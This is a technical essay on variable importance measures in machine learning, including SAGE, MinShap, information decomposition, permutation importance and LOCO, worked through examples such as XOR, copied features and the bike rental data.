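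Another way around the proof is to pack several answers into one number. A score could be 0 for no association, 1 for an unconditional association only, 2 for an association given the rest only, and 3 for both. A score could also encode the amounts. On its own, the second witness's report carried 0.531 bits about the coin, and given the first report it carried 0.211 bits. Alternating the digits gives 0.523111, from which both amounts can be recovered. The proof doesn't apply to these codes because they don't rely on zero to answer both questions. But each code is a list of answers written as one number, so a feature coded 2 is not more important than a feature coded 1.

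Finally, if the analyst knows that the features are independent and their effects additive, the nulls coincide, and one score can identify all of them. The analyst can't learn this from the score itself, because an unconditional score can be zero both for an irrelevant feature and for one of the two inputs to an XOR.

### The Shapley average

The main candidate for a score that covers everything averages a feature's contribution over all sets of other features. Covert and colleagues proposed it because simpler scores undervalue some features. Leaving out one feature at a time makes two perfectly correlated features both look unimportant, and testing each feature alone gives too little credit to features that work together.

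Their solution comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players, and the payoff of a set S is v(S), the drop in expected loss from knowing the features in S. The *SAGE value* (short for Shapley additive global importance) of X_j is

φ_j = Σ_S w(S) [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all sets of other features. The weight w(S) is 1/p divided by the number of sets that have the same size as S, so each size from 0 to p − 1 counts equally. An equivalent recipe is to put the features in random order, reveal them one at a time, and average what X_j adds when its turn comes.

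Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. Three of these conditions are that the values sum to v of the full set, that features that always contribute equally get equal values, and that a feature that never contributes gets zero.

Under cross-entropy and with an optimal model, each difference in brackets is I(X_j; Y | X_S). With two features, the formula reduces to

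φ_1 = ½ I(X_1; Y) + ½ I(X_1; Y | X_2)

The table below gives the results, in bits, of applying it to three data sets. In the third, Y is a pair of independent fair coin flips. X_1 shows the first flip half the time and is blank otherwise, and X_2 does the same for the second flip.

| Data | X_1 alone | X_1 given X_2 | SAGE value of X_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X_1 ⊕ X_2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| X_1 and X_2 are identical copies of Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
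| X_1 and X_2 each show their own coin half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

X_2 also gets 0.5 in every row, so the SAGE values are the same for all three data sets. But an analyst who drops X_1 loses all of the available information in the XOR data, none in the copies, and half in the last data set.

Any rule that divides the total between the features and gives interchangeable features equal scores will match Shapley's result here. In each row the two features are interchangeable and together carry one bit, so each gets half a bit. Weighting the two terms unequally doesn't help much. With weights of ¾ on the first term and ¼ on the second, XOR scores 0.25 and the copies 0.75, but a feature that carries a third of a bit alone and nothing more once the other is known also scores 0.25.

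The same thing happens with more features. If ten features are all copies of Y, the first one revealed provides the whole bit and the other nine add nothing. If Y is the parity of ten independent coins, the first nine add nothing and the last provides the whole bit. In a random order, each feature has a one in ten chance of coming first and the same chance of coming last, so every feature scores 0.1 bits in both data sets. Duplicating a column that copies Y therefore lowers its score, from 1 bit for a single column to 0.5 for two and 0.1 for ten, although each column still determines Y completely.

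Covert and colleagues also describe SAGE values as an approximation of v. The sum of the SAGE values of the features in a set estimates v for that set, and it is the best fit among additive estimates under a particular weighting of the sets. For both XOR and the copies, the estimate is 0.5 bits for each feature and 1 bit for the pair. The estimate for the pair is correct, but the estimate for a single feature is 0.5 bits too high for XOR and 0.5 bits too low for the copies.

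### What a non-zero SAGE value means

Ewald and colleagues show that, with cross-entropy loss and an optimal model, the SAGE value of X_j is non-zero exactly when X_j is associated with Y given at least one set of other features, possibly the empty one. The value is a weighted sum of the terms I(X_j; Y | X_S), one for every set S of other features. All the weights are positive and no term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. Under squared loss, a non-zero value still implies that such a set exists, but a zero value doesn't rule one out, because squared loss misses associations that leave the mean of Y unchanged.

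So we can use the SAGE value to answer a fourth question, whether X_j is associated with Y in any context. In the older terminology, it is positive for strongly and weakly relevant features and zero for irrelevant ones. This is useful in the Correlated XOR problem, for example, where the SAGE values separate X_2 from X_3, which none of the four older definitions could do. X_1 gets 2/3 of a bit because it completes the XOR unless it comes before both X_2 and X_4, the mirror image of X_2. X_2 and X_4 get 1/6 of a bit each, and X_3 and X_5, which are unrelated to the target, get exactly zero.

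The 1/6 does not show which sets make X_2 informative. An analyst interested in a particular set needs the individual terms of the sum rather than their average.

### Taking the minimum instead

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, keep the individual terms and replace the average by the smallest one:

MinShap_j = min_S [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

They want to find redundant features, which add nothing once all the others are known, and they use a chain X_1 → X_2 → X_3 → Y to show why an average is unsuitable for this. X_1 is standard normal, and each later variable is the previous one plus independent noise of variance 1. Only X_3 adds anything to the other two features. But under squared loss the Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, because X_1 and X_2 are informative as long as X_3 is unknown. The minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so only X_3 keeps a positive score.

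The method relies on a condition that Zheng and Raskutti call *null monotonicity*. If X_j adds nothing to a set S, it must also add nothing to any set that contains S. The amount that X_j adds may otherwise rise or fall as the set grows.

Under this condition, the minimum is zero exactly when X_j adds nothing to the full set of other features. If X_j adds nothing to the full set, the minimum is zero even without the condition, because the minimum is taken over sets that include the full one. Conversely, if the minimum is zero, X_j adds nothing to some set S, and by null monotonicity it adds nothing to the full set either.

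XOR breaks the condition. X_1 adds nothing to the empty set and one bit to X_2, so its minimum is 0, and the same holds for X_2. MinShap then labels both features redundant, although removing either one leaves a prediction no better than chance. Two identical copies of Y also get a minimum of 0 each, but here the label is correct because each copy adds nothing to the other. The minimum is 0 in both data sets, just as the average was one half in both, so neither score distinguishes them. A suppressor whose unconditional association cancels exactly, such as X_1 in the linear suppressor case, also gets a minimum of 0.

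Under cross-entropy and without null monotonicity, a positive minimum means that X_j is associated with Y given every set of other features. Whether X_j meets this condition is a fifth question. The condition is strict because the score is zero if X_j adds nothing to even one of these sets.

Zheng and Raskutti argue that null monotonicity follows from two assumptions: faithfulness, which rules out XOR and exact cancellation, and *no reverse causation*, which means that Y does not influence any feature. Their proof has a gap because it covers only colliders that Y influences, and a collider can also lie between two features. In the earlier example, age and a gene variant both shift a marker. Age adds nothing on its own but adds something once the marker is known, so null monotonicity fails even though both assumptions can hold.

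The result about the minimum still holds under those assumptions if the causal graph has no hidden variables. If Y influences no feature, the only features associated with Y given all the others are its direct causes. Conditioning cannot block the arrow from a direct cause to Y, so by faithfulness a direct cause is associated with Y given every set of other features. A feature that adds nothing to some set is thus not a direct cause, and therefore adds nothing to the full set. For age, both the minimum and the contribution to the full set are zero.

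### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

With two features, it is possible to say exactly what separates the unconditional answer from the conditional one. *Partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides what X_1 and X_2 carry about Y into four parts:

- R, the redundant information
- U_1, the information unique to X_1
- U_2, the information unique to X_2
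- S, the synergistic information

The parts have to satisfy three equations:

I(X_1; Y) = U_1 + R

I(X_2; Y) = U_2 + R

I(X_1, X_2; Y) = U_1 + U_2 + R + S

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives I(X_1; Y | X_2) = U_1 + S. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) also uses this relation. Knowing X_2 removes the redundant part, R, from what X_1 can add, because X_2 has already provided it, and makes the synergistic part, S, available. The unconditional and conditional amounts both include U_1 and differ by R − S, the interaction information.

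Under cross-entropy, we can then write all four scores for X_1 in terms of the same parts. The last column of the table is for Y = X_1 AND X_2, where X_1 and X_2 are independent fair coin flips coded as 0 or 1.

| Score for X_1 | Parts | XOR | Copies | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | U_1 + R | 0 | 1 | 0.311 |
| Given X_2 | U_1 + S | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| SAGE value | U_1 + (R + S)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.406 |
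| MinShap | U_1 + min(R, S) | 0 | 0 | 0.311 |

The SAGE value weights redundancy and synergy by one half each, so replacing some of one with an equal amount of the other leaves the value unchanged. MinShap includes only the smaller of the two, so if a feature has only redundancy or only synergy, that amount adds nothing to its score.

Three equations are not enough to determine the four parts in general, but they do settle the extreme cases if no part may be negative. In XOR, neither feature alone carries any information about the target, so R, U_1 and U_2 are zero and S is 1 bit. For two copies, R is 1 bit and the other parts are zero. For AND, however, Van Santen and colleagues show that R can be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits. If R is 0, each feature has 0.311 bits of unique information and the synergy is 0.189 bits. If R is 0.311 bits, there is no unique information and the synergy is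 0.5 bits.

Choosing a value requires an extra definition of what it means for two features to carry "the same" information, and sensible definitions conflict. For example, each witness's report adds 0.211 bits to the other's. Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a definition in which unique information may depend only on how each witness relates to the coin. The witnesses are equally reliable, so neither has any unique information, and the 0.211 bits are synergy. Another method, *Hi-Fi*, counts the same 0.211 bits as unique and finds no synergy. Both definitions satisfy all three equations.

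*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches since 2010 and reports no consensus on which is best. Williams and Beer's own measure drew objections almost at once, because it gives one bit of redundancy when the features are two independent coin flips and Y lists both, even though the flips share no information. Later authors proposed further axioms to exclude such results, but some of these contradict each other, so no measure can satisfy them all. The decomposition also quickly becomes harder as features are added, because it has four parts for two features, 18 for three and 166 for four.

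The disagreement does not affect the two amounts an analyst would want to compare, I(X_1; Y) and I(X_1; Y | X_2). These are ordinary information quantities, as is their difference, R − S, and every decomposition has to reproduce all three. The open question is how much redundancy and synergy are present together when their difference is small.

Hi-Fi is also a feature importance method, but it reports three numbers instead of one. Its unique part is the minimum of I(X_j; Y | X_S) over all sets S, as in MinShap under cross-entropy. The redundant part is the drop from I(X_j; Y) to that minimum, and the synergistic part is the rise from I(X_j; Y) to the maximum. For X_1, this gives (0, 0, 1) in XOR and (0, 1, 0) for the copies, so the scores distinguish the two cases. But Hi-Fi cannot detect redundancy and synergy that cancel. In the earlier example built from the coins A, B and C, X_1 carries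 one bit with or without X_2, so Hi-Fi counts that bit as unique. A more natural reading is that A is redundant and B ⊕ C is synergistic.

### The case for a single meaning

Not everyone accepts that different importance scores may measure different kinds of association. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose a *minimal axiom* for every importance measure: the importance of X_j is zero if and only if X_j is independent of Y given all the other features.

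Their main argument is that importance should reflect predictive power, and removing a feature that adds nothing to the rest does not make predictions worse. The axiom also gives importance measures the same null hypothesis as variable selection, the search for the smallest set of features that predicts as well as all of them, so researchers can use statistical tests with known error rates. Finally, it keeps explanations short, whereas SAGE tends to assign some importance to almost every feature when the features are correlated.

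They illustrate the last point with two normally distributed features that have a correlation of 0.6 and a target that is a multiple of the first. Once the first feature is known, the second adds nothing. Alone, the second accounts for 0.6² = 36% of the target's variance, and its SAGE value under squared loss is half of that, or 18%. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider this a false discovery and reject both SAGE and LOCI (the gain from using a feature alone) because neither satisfies the axiom. They overstate slightly when they write that SAGE gives zero only to features independent of the target and of all other features, because X_3 in Correlated XOR gets zero even though it is the mirror image of X_5.

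The 18% is a false discovery only if the aim was to find association given the other feature. The unconditional association is real, since anyone who has measured only the second feature can use it to predict the target. The axiom is also less minimal than its name suggests, because its "if and only if" fixes exactly which features score zero. It therefore selects one null, and by the impossibility argument any score that satisfies it must fail to identify the others. The same argument explains why LOCI fails the axiom and why a score that satisfies the axiom fails to identify unconditional association.

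Reyero Lobo and colleagues support their position by quoting Covert and colleagues' definition of important features as those whose absence makes a model perform worse. But Covert and colleagues introduce that definition while discussing models with access to various subsets of the features, and they then average over all those subsets. The definition doesn't specify which other features are present when X_j is absent, which is the point in dispute.

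The axiom also makes a feature's importance depend on which other features are in the table. In the noisy chain X_1 → X_2 → Y, X_1 is important when X_2 is missing from the table, but its importance drops to zero when X_2 is added, even though X_1 and Y have not changed. If a feature has exact copies in the table, every copy gets zero importance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and suggest filtering out repeated features beforehand or choosing one to represent each group. That makes the problem well defined, but the analyst's choice of which copy to keep then determines which one is important.

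The two sides disagree less on the broader question than the word "axiom" implies. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call importance inherently subjective and do not expect a single index to suit every use. Their example is house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area overlap. They would discount both features when measuring unique contributions, but not necessarily when looking for useful predictors.

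The minimal axiom is the right requirement for a doctor who will order all ten tests unless one proves unnecessary. But a doctor looking for clues to the biology would lose every marker whose information also appears elsewhere in the table. And a doctor who wants to know whether three cheap markers can replace an expensive one would get an answer that assumes six further test results, which the patient may never have.

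## Measuring unconditional association, and the dispute over permutation importance

A doctor who wants to know whether a marker on its own is associated with a disease needs only two columns of data, the marker and the diagnosis. Correlation, mutual information and LOCI can all be computed from those two columns. *Permutation feature importance* (PFI), one of the most popular importance scores, uses a model trained on all the features, and researchers disagree about which kind of association it reflects.

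### Correlation and mutual information

The *correlation* of X_j and Y is their covariance divided by both standard deviations:

corr(X_j, Y) = Cov(X_j, Y) / (sd(X_j) · sd(Y))

Computing the Pearson correlation between X_j and Y takes one pass through the data and doesn't require choosing a model. Its square is the share of Y's variance that the best straight-line prediction from X_j accounts for. A non-zero population correlation implies that X_j and Y are dependent, but a correlation of zero rules out only a linear trend, unless the two variables are jointly normal, in which case they are independent.

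Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X². X determines Y completely, but the covariance is E[X³] − E[X] E[X²] = 0, because Y falls as X goes from −1 to 0 and rises by the same amount from 0 to 1. If X were 0, 1 or 2 instead, the same rule would give a correlation of 0.96. A low correlation may therefore just reflect the range of values in the data.

Mutual information has no such blind spot, because it is zero only when the two variables are independent. In terms of probabilities, it is

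I(X_j; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

For Y = X² with X equal to −1, 0 or 1, this is 0.918 bits, which is all of the uncertainty about Y.

Mutual information is hard to estimate. Its formula uses probabilities, so an analyst with continuous data has to sort the values into bins or estimate a density, and the result tends to be too high. With ten bins for each variable and 1,000 rows, the estimate for two independent variables averages about 0.058 bits, although the true value is zero. To account for this, analysts commonly shuffle Y many times and compare the original estimate with those from the shuffled data.

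Ewald and colleagues suggest that direct tests of independence, including those based on mutual information, are a particularly natural way to check for unconditional association, since it involves only the feature and the target.

### LOCI, and the same quantity from a full model

LOCI, short for "leave one covariate in", is the gain from using X_j as the only feature. The analyst fits a model to X_j alone and compares its loss on new data with the loss of the best constant prediction c:

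LOCI_j = E[L(Y, c)] − E[L(Y, f_j(X_j))]

For optimal predictors this is v({j}), the value function of a single feature, so under cross-entropy it equals I(X_j; Y).

Under squared loss, a positive LOCI still implies an association, but a LOCI of zero does not rule one out. When Y = X², LOCI for predicting Y from X is 2/9, the whole variance of Y. LOCI for predicting X from Y is zero, because the average of X is 0 whatever Y is.

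In the linear model with two features, LOCI for X_1 is how much X_1 alone reduces the loss. This reduction was 0.81 in the proxy case and 0 in the suppressor case.

The *conditional SAGE value function* of one feature gives the same quantity but takes more steps to compute. The analyst starts with a model that uses all the features. For each value of X_j, the analyst draws the other features from their distribution given that value and averages the model's predictions. If the model is optimal under squared loss, this average is E[Y | X_j], which is also what an optimal one-feature model would predict. Ewald and colleagues point out that this method requires the joint distribution of all the other features given X_j, which is hard to estimate, while fitting a one-feature model takes much less work.

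Neither route is reliable with a poor model. If X_1 and Y are unrelated standard normal variables and the model uses X_1 as its prediction of Y, the squared loss is 2, compared with 1 for a constant prediction of zero. The score is then −1, although there is no association. In a simulation with random forests (averages of many decision trees), Reyero Lobo and colleagues also found negative LOCI scores for features that did influence the target.

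For example, a single fully grown tree with one continuous feature predicts each new case by the outcome of a neighbouring training case. The prediction error then includes the noise in both outcomes, so the score is negative for any feature that explains less than half of the target's variance. Averaging many trees reduces the problem, and a smoother one-feature model largely avoids it.

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), which describes software for computing importance scores, calls LOCI rarely useful in practice because better tools exist for studying one feature and one target. That is fair if the aim is to test for an association. But LOCI is in units of loss, so an analyst can compare it with the gain from adding the same feature to other features.

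### How permutation importance works

Leo Breiman introduced PFI for random forests in 2001, but the procedure works with any model:

1. Fit a model to all the features and measure its average loss, preferably on data held back from the fitting.
2. Shuffle the values of X_j among the rows, leaving Y and every other feature in place.
3. Measure the loss of the same model on the shuffled table.
4. Subtract the original loss, and average the result over several shuffles.

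The population version is

PFI_j = E[L(Y, f(X̃_j, X_-j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

where X̃_j has the same distribution as X_j but is independent of Y and of all the other features. The method is cheap because the analyst fits only one model.

Shuffling X_j breaks its links to both Y and the other features, and breaking either can raise the loss. Ewald and colleagues prove that a non-zero PFI implies an unconditional association between X_j and Y if X_j is independent of the other features given Y. If X_j were also independent of Y, it would be independent of Y and the other features jointly. Shuffling X_j would then leave the joint distribution unchanged, so no model's loss could change.

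For the doctor, this demanding condition means that the marker is unrelated to the other markers both among people with the disease and among people without it. To conclude from a PFI of zero that X_j and Y are independent, Ewald and colleagues must assume more, namely that the model is optimal under cross-entropy and that the feature is independent of the others both given Y and without conditioning. They consider such assumptions typically unrealistic.

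They also give two examples of what can happen otherwise. In one, X_1 and Y are independent standard normal variables, X_2 is an exact copy of X_1, and the model is f(x) = x_1 − x_2. The model always predicts 0, so its squared loss is 1. Shuffling X_1 changes the error to Y − X̃_1 + X_2, the sum of three independent terms of variance 1, so the loss rises to 3. PFI is therefore 2, even though X_1 has no association with Y, alone or given X_2.

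The other example is XOR with a perfect model. The features are independent and X_1 has no unconditional association with Y, but shuffling X_1 makes the prediction wrong half the time. PFI is therefore 0.5 under squared loss and infinite under cross-entropy, because the model assigns the true outcome a probability of zero in those cases.

### PFI for the optimal model

Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that PFI has little to do with unconditional association and instead follows association given all other features. They define it for the optimal predictor, m(X) = E[Y | X], and assume that Y = m(X) + ε with noise ε independent of the features. (They make a similar assumption for yes-or-no targets.) Under squared loss, PFI is then the average squared change in the prediction:

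PFI_j = E[(m(X) − m(X̃_j, X_-j))²]

This is zero only if shuffling X_j leaves the predictions unchanged, which they take to mean that m does not use X_j. Under their noise assumption, m does not use X_j exactly when X_j is independent of Y given all the other features. So a feature that is strongly associated with Y on its own still gets zero if it adds no information about Y beyond the other features, because the optimal model does not use it.

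We can test this claim with the linear model, where shuffling X_1 changes the prediction by b_1(X̃_1 − X_1). The difference X̃_1 − X_1 has variance 2, so PFI is 2b_1². Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove the corresponding result for a linear model fitted by least squares. For the proxy, PFI is 0 and LOCI is 0.81. For the suppressor, PFI is 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 and LOCI is 0. In both cases, PFI gives the same answer as the association given X_2 on whether X_1 matters, and the opposite answer to the unconditional association.

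PFI does not measure how much a feature adds to a model that already uses the others. Adding the suppressor to a model that already uses X_2 reduces the loss by 0.2304, less than a third of its PFI. This reduction, b_1²(1 − r²), depends on the correlation r, but the PFI, 2b_1², does not. With b_1 = 1 and r = 0.99, PFI is 2, although removing X_1 and refitting the model would increase the loss by only about 0.02.

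PFI and LOCI can also rank a set of features in opposite orders. In the simulation by Fröhlich and colleagues, LOCI under squared loss is 2.25 for each of the two features in the equation and 2.56 for each of the three outside it. The optimal model's PFI is 2 for the features in the equation and 0 for the others.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) describe PFI in terms of the model's dependence on the feature, without referring to either association. They show that, for a model that predicts perfectly, PFI under squared loss is twice an index that is zero exactly when the model does not depend on the feature. In Raskutti and colleagues' terms, PFI then identifies a functional null, which is a fact about the model. It becomes a fact about the data only if the model's use of a feature matches some association in the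 data, which Reyero Lobo and colleagues' assumptions are meant to guarantee.

### What divides the two sides

Much of the disagreement comes from using the name PFI for two different quantities. Burk and colleagues distinguish three things an importance analysis can describe: one fitted model, a learning algorithm that produces a new model for each sample, and the optimal predictor for the underlying process. Ewald and colleagues define PFI for any fitted model, so f(x) = x_1 − x_2 is a legitimate counterexample. Reyero Lobo and colleagues define PFI for the optimal predictor and treat any departure from that predictor as estimation error.

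Their rule that no feature may be an exact function of the others also excludes the copied features in this counterexample, and their definition needs a rule of this kind. If X_2 = X_1 and Y is unrelated to both, the models f(x) = 0 and f(x) = x_1 − x_2 make identical predictions on all possible data, and both are optimal. But the PFI of X_1 is 0 for the first model and 2 for the second, so "the PFI of the optimal model" has no single value.

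The XOR example is not really in dispute, because its features are independent, its model is optimal, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues use a version of it themselves. Both sides therefore accept that PFI can be positive without an unconditional association.

Ewald and colleagues go further and argue that PFI cannot be suitable for conditional association, because it relates to unconditional association and no score can give insight into both. This doesn't follow, because the argument does not apply where the two null hypotheses coincide. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions that link a PFI of zero to unconditional independence, X_j is also independent of Y given the other features.

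Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested whether real models come close enough to the optimal one, using about a dozen kinds of model on eight simulated problems, most of them with correlations of up to 0.9. Features with no association with the target given the other features generally had negligible PFI. However, some of these features had small positive scores in neural networks and nearest-neighbour models when correlations were high.

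Each side can cite the same results from an example by Burk and colleagues. They generated 5,000 rows with Y = 2X_1 + X_3 + noise. X_2 has a correlation of 0.8 with X_1 but is not in the equation, and X_4 is unrelated to all the other variables. The table compares the PFI of one random forest with the population values for the true equation.

| Feature | LOCI, population | PFI, population | PFI, fitted forest |
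|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 | 4 | 8 | 6.67 |
| X_2 | 2.56 | 0 | 0.152 |
| X_3 | 1 | 2 | 1.82 |
| X_4 | 0 | 0 | 0.00002 |

The forest's score for X_2 is far closer to 0 than to 2.56, as Reyero Lobo and colleagues would expect. But it is about 7,500 times the score for X_4, because the forest sometimes uses X_2 in place of X_1. When Burk and colleagues switched to boosted trees and measured PFI as a loss of R² (the share of variance explained), X_2 scored only 0.001, but its 95% interval still excluded zero. An analyst who took every significant PFI as evidence of association given the other features would be wrong about X_2.

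Nearly identical features cause a similar problem. In one of Ewald and colleagues' simulations, a fitted linear model contained the term 0.36x_1 − 0.36x_2 for two such features, both unrelated to the target, and both received positive PFI. Reyero Lobo and colleagues rightly call this an estimation problem. The two features differ by a small amount of noise, so the set-up satisfies their rule against exact functions, although they say it doesn't. Following the rule therefore doesn't always prevent the error.

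### Predictions where there are no data

Shuffling also creates rows that could never occur. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status forces the model to make predictions for pregnant men.

This is a problem for the definition as well as for estimation. Suppose half the people in a table are men, a tenth are pregnant women, and Y is 1 for pregnancy and 0 otherwise, plus noise. One model uses only pregnancy status. Another predicts 0 for every man and uses pregnancy status for women. Both are optimal, and they agree on every person who could exist. Shuffling sex turns 5% of the rows into pregnant men, for whom the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 0. The PFI of sex is therefore 0 for the first model and 0.05 for the second.

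Neither feature is an exact function of the other, so Reyero Lobo and colleagues' rule does not exclude this case. Their result needs a further condition, for example that every combination of values created by shuffling can also occur in the data. Jointly normal features that are not perfectly correlated satisfy this condition, but many real datasets do not.

Even when such combinations are possible, they may be too rare for a model to learn. Hooker and Mentch drew 200 points with Y = X_1 + noise and an irrelevant X_2 that had a correlation of 0.9 with X_1. Where there were data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on X_1. In the two empty corners of the square, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree reused its prediction from whichever populated corner its splits grouped with the empty one, so the forest's prediction depended on X_2 too. Since shuffling moves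 many points into those empty corners, X_2 appeared important. Neural networks had a different weakness, in that their predictions varied much more from one fit to the next in the empty regions.

In a larger simulation, the target was a weighted sum of ten features, and X_1 to X_5 all had a weight of 1. When the features were independent, linear models, forests and neural networks produced the same PFI ranking. When X_1 and X_2 had a correlation of 0.9, PFI for the forests and networks ranked those two above X_3, X_4 and X_5, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The ranking for the linear models remained correct. Hooker and Mentch conclude that PFI becomes misleading when a flexible model is used with correlated features.

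Borgonovo and colleagues repeated this simulation but counted ordinary PFI as wrong even for the linear model. The true equation gives X_1 a PFI of 0.167 at any correlation. Their reference value is 0.033, the score X_1 would have if its new values preserved its correlation with X_2. A linear model with a PFI of 0.167 has extrapolated correctly, and its score differs from the reference value because the two numbers measure different things. Only the forest's score, which rose above 0.167, shows an extrapolation error.

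Their analysis of Boston house prices contains a clearer error. The data cover 506 areas with 13 features, and the price has a variance of about 84. A linear regression with pairwise interactions explained 92% of the variance in test data, but its PFI for the share of land zoned for large lots was about 220. With that feature shuffled, the model was therefore much less accurate than predicting the average price everywhere. When Borgonovo and colleagues kept the shuffled values consistent with the other features, the score fell to 0.72. The random forest's score changed much less, probably because a forest averages prices from its training data, whereas a product of two features can grow without limit.

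### The bike rentals

Both sides of the dispute cite the same public data set on bike rentals, which covers 731 days in 2011 and 2012. Ewald and colleagues predicted daily rentals from 12 features, using a random forest that explained 90% of the variance in test data. They found that PFI ranked the features differently from LOCO, the rise in loss when the model is refitted without a feature.

The paper is inconsistent about what LOCO found. Its introduction lists temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the top six features for both methods. A later discussion bases its conclusions about LOCO on weather situation, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday. Only temperature and season appear in both lists, so the example is weak evidence about any other feature.

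Ewald and colleagues conclude that the features in the later list are associated with rentals given all the other features. They also say that the top five features by PFI tend to share information with other features, or may not be associated with rentals at all. The analyst can't tell from the rankings alone which of these is true, but could compute LOCI or mutual information for each feature to find out.

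Reyero Lobo and colleagues used the same data to argue against the claim that PFI can be high for features unrelated to the target. They focused on the year. With boosted trees, its PFI was about zero, and so were the scores that measure association given all other features. Its LOCI and conditional SAGE scores were positive. Forests, neural networks and support vector regression gave similar results.

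This fits their account of PFI, but one feature with a PFI of zero cannot refute a claim about what is possible for other features. The year is also an awkward choice. In a table that includes the number of days since the start of 2011, as Ewald and colleagues' table did, that number determines the year exactly, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues' own assumption excludes such a dependence.

They acknowledge that the year may matter in ways their models missed, so they also added an artificial feature that has no information of its own and a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real features. Its PFI was again about zero. This is better evidence because the correct answer is known.

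Other analyses of the bike data disagree about the year. Hooker and Mentch predicted the logarithm of hourly rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high by PFI but low when they refitted the forest after shuffling, and they warn that selecting features by PFI could have favoured temperature over the year. Refitting measures what a feature adds to the others, so the year apparently did add something in their table. Burk and colleagues used two programs to compute CFI, which redraws a feature given all the others, and got different scores for the year. They attribute this to how the programs generate the new values. Whether the year matters given the other features therefore seems to depend on the table, the time scale and the software, but checking its unconditional association with rentals requires only the year and rentals columns.

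### Why "marginal" SAGE does not measure marginal association

Conditional SAGE draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones. This takes a lot of computation, so Covert and colleagues also proposed a faster version, *marginal SAGE*, which draws the unknown features from their overall distribution and ignores the known ones. "Marginal" here refers to this way of drawing values, not to marginal association.

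In the linear model, averaging over X_2 in this way leaves the prediction b_1 X_1. For the proxy, this prediction is always 0, so the marginal value function of X_1 is 0, although X_1 alone could reduce the loss by 0.81. For the suppressor, the prediction is −0.6X_1. Since X_1 has no unconditional association with Y, this prediction only adds error, and the marginal value function is −0.36.

Ewald and colleagues show that the marginal value function reflects unconditional association if the model is optimal and X_j is independent of the other features, because the two ways of drawing the missing features are then identical. They offer no such rule for the full marginal SAGE value, which averages over all sets of features.

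Reyero Lobo and colleagues claim that marginal SAGE and its value function are each zero exactly when X_j has no association with Y given all other features. They prove only one direction, that a feature the optimal model ignores gets zero. The other direction fails for the value function when Y is the XOR of X_1 and X_2. Averaging over X_2 then gives a prediction of ½ whatever X_1 is, so the value for X_1 is zero even though X_1 is essential.

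The suppressor is a counterexample for the full marginal SAGE value. With two features, this value is the average of what X_1 adds to the empty set, b_1² + 2r b_1 b_2, and what it adds to X_2, which is b_1². The result is

b_1 (b_1 + r b_2)

This is the coefficient of X_1 multiplied by the covariance of X_1 and Y. It is zero if X_1 has no association with Y unconditionally or none given X_2, so the proxy and the suppressor both score zero.

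| Measure for X_1, squared loss | Formula | Proxy | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCI, or conditional SAGE value function | (b_1 + r b_2)² | 0.81 | 0 |
| Gain when added to X_2 | b_1² (1 − r²) | 0 | 0.2304 |
| PFI | 2b_1² | 0 | 0.72 |
| Marginal SAGE value function | b_1² + 2r b_1 b_2 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Marginal SAGE value | b_1 (b_1 + r b_2) | 0 | 0 |

The marginal SAGE value can also be negative for a feature that has both kinds of association. If the suppressor's coefficient is −0.5 instead of −0.6, the suppressor has a covariance of 0.1 with Y and a marginal SAGE value of −0.05, even though it reduces the loss both alone and when added to X_2.

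## Measuring association given all other features

Suppose the doctor already orders all ten tests and wants to know what each marker adds to the other nine. An analyst can refit the model without the marker, redraw the marker's values, or average the marker out of the model's predictions. With squared loss and optimal models, these procedures give the same population value up to a factor of two. They differ in what the analyst has to model, how long they take and how much their estimates vary.

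### Refitting, redrawing and averaging

*LOCO*, short for "leave one covariate out", compares two models. The analyst trains one on all the features and another, with the same learning algorithm, on all features except X_j. LOCO is the difference between their losses on new data:

LOCO_j = E[L(Y, f_-j(X_-j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

*Conditional feature importance* (CFI) needs only one model of the target. In each row of new data, the analyst replaces X_j with a random value X̃_j from the distribution of X_j among cases that share the row's other features. CFI is the resulting rise in loss:

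CFI_j = E[L(Y, f(X̃_j, X_-j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

The new value may depend on Y or the row's original X_j only through the other features. Unlike PFI's shuffling, this redrawing cannot create pregnant men, because everyone whose pregnancy status is "yes" is a woman.

The *surplus*, v(all) − v(all but j), also uses one model and redrawn values. The analyst draws many values of X_j for each row, averages the model's predictions over them, and compares the loss of the averaged prediction with the original loss. CFI averages the losses instead of the predictions.

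| Procedure | Models of Y, for p features | Other modelling | Draws per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | p + 1 | none | none |
| CFI | 1 | each X_j given the rest | one or more |
| Surplus | 1 | each X_j given the rest | many |

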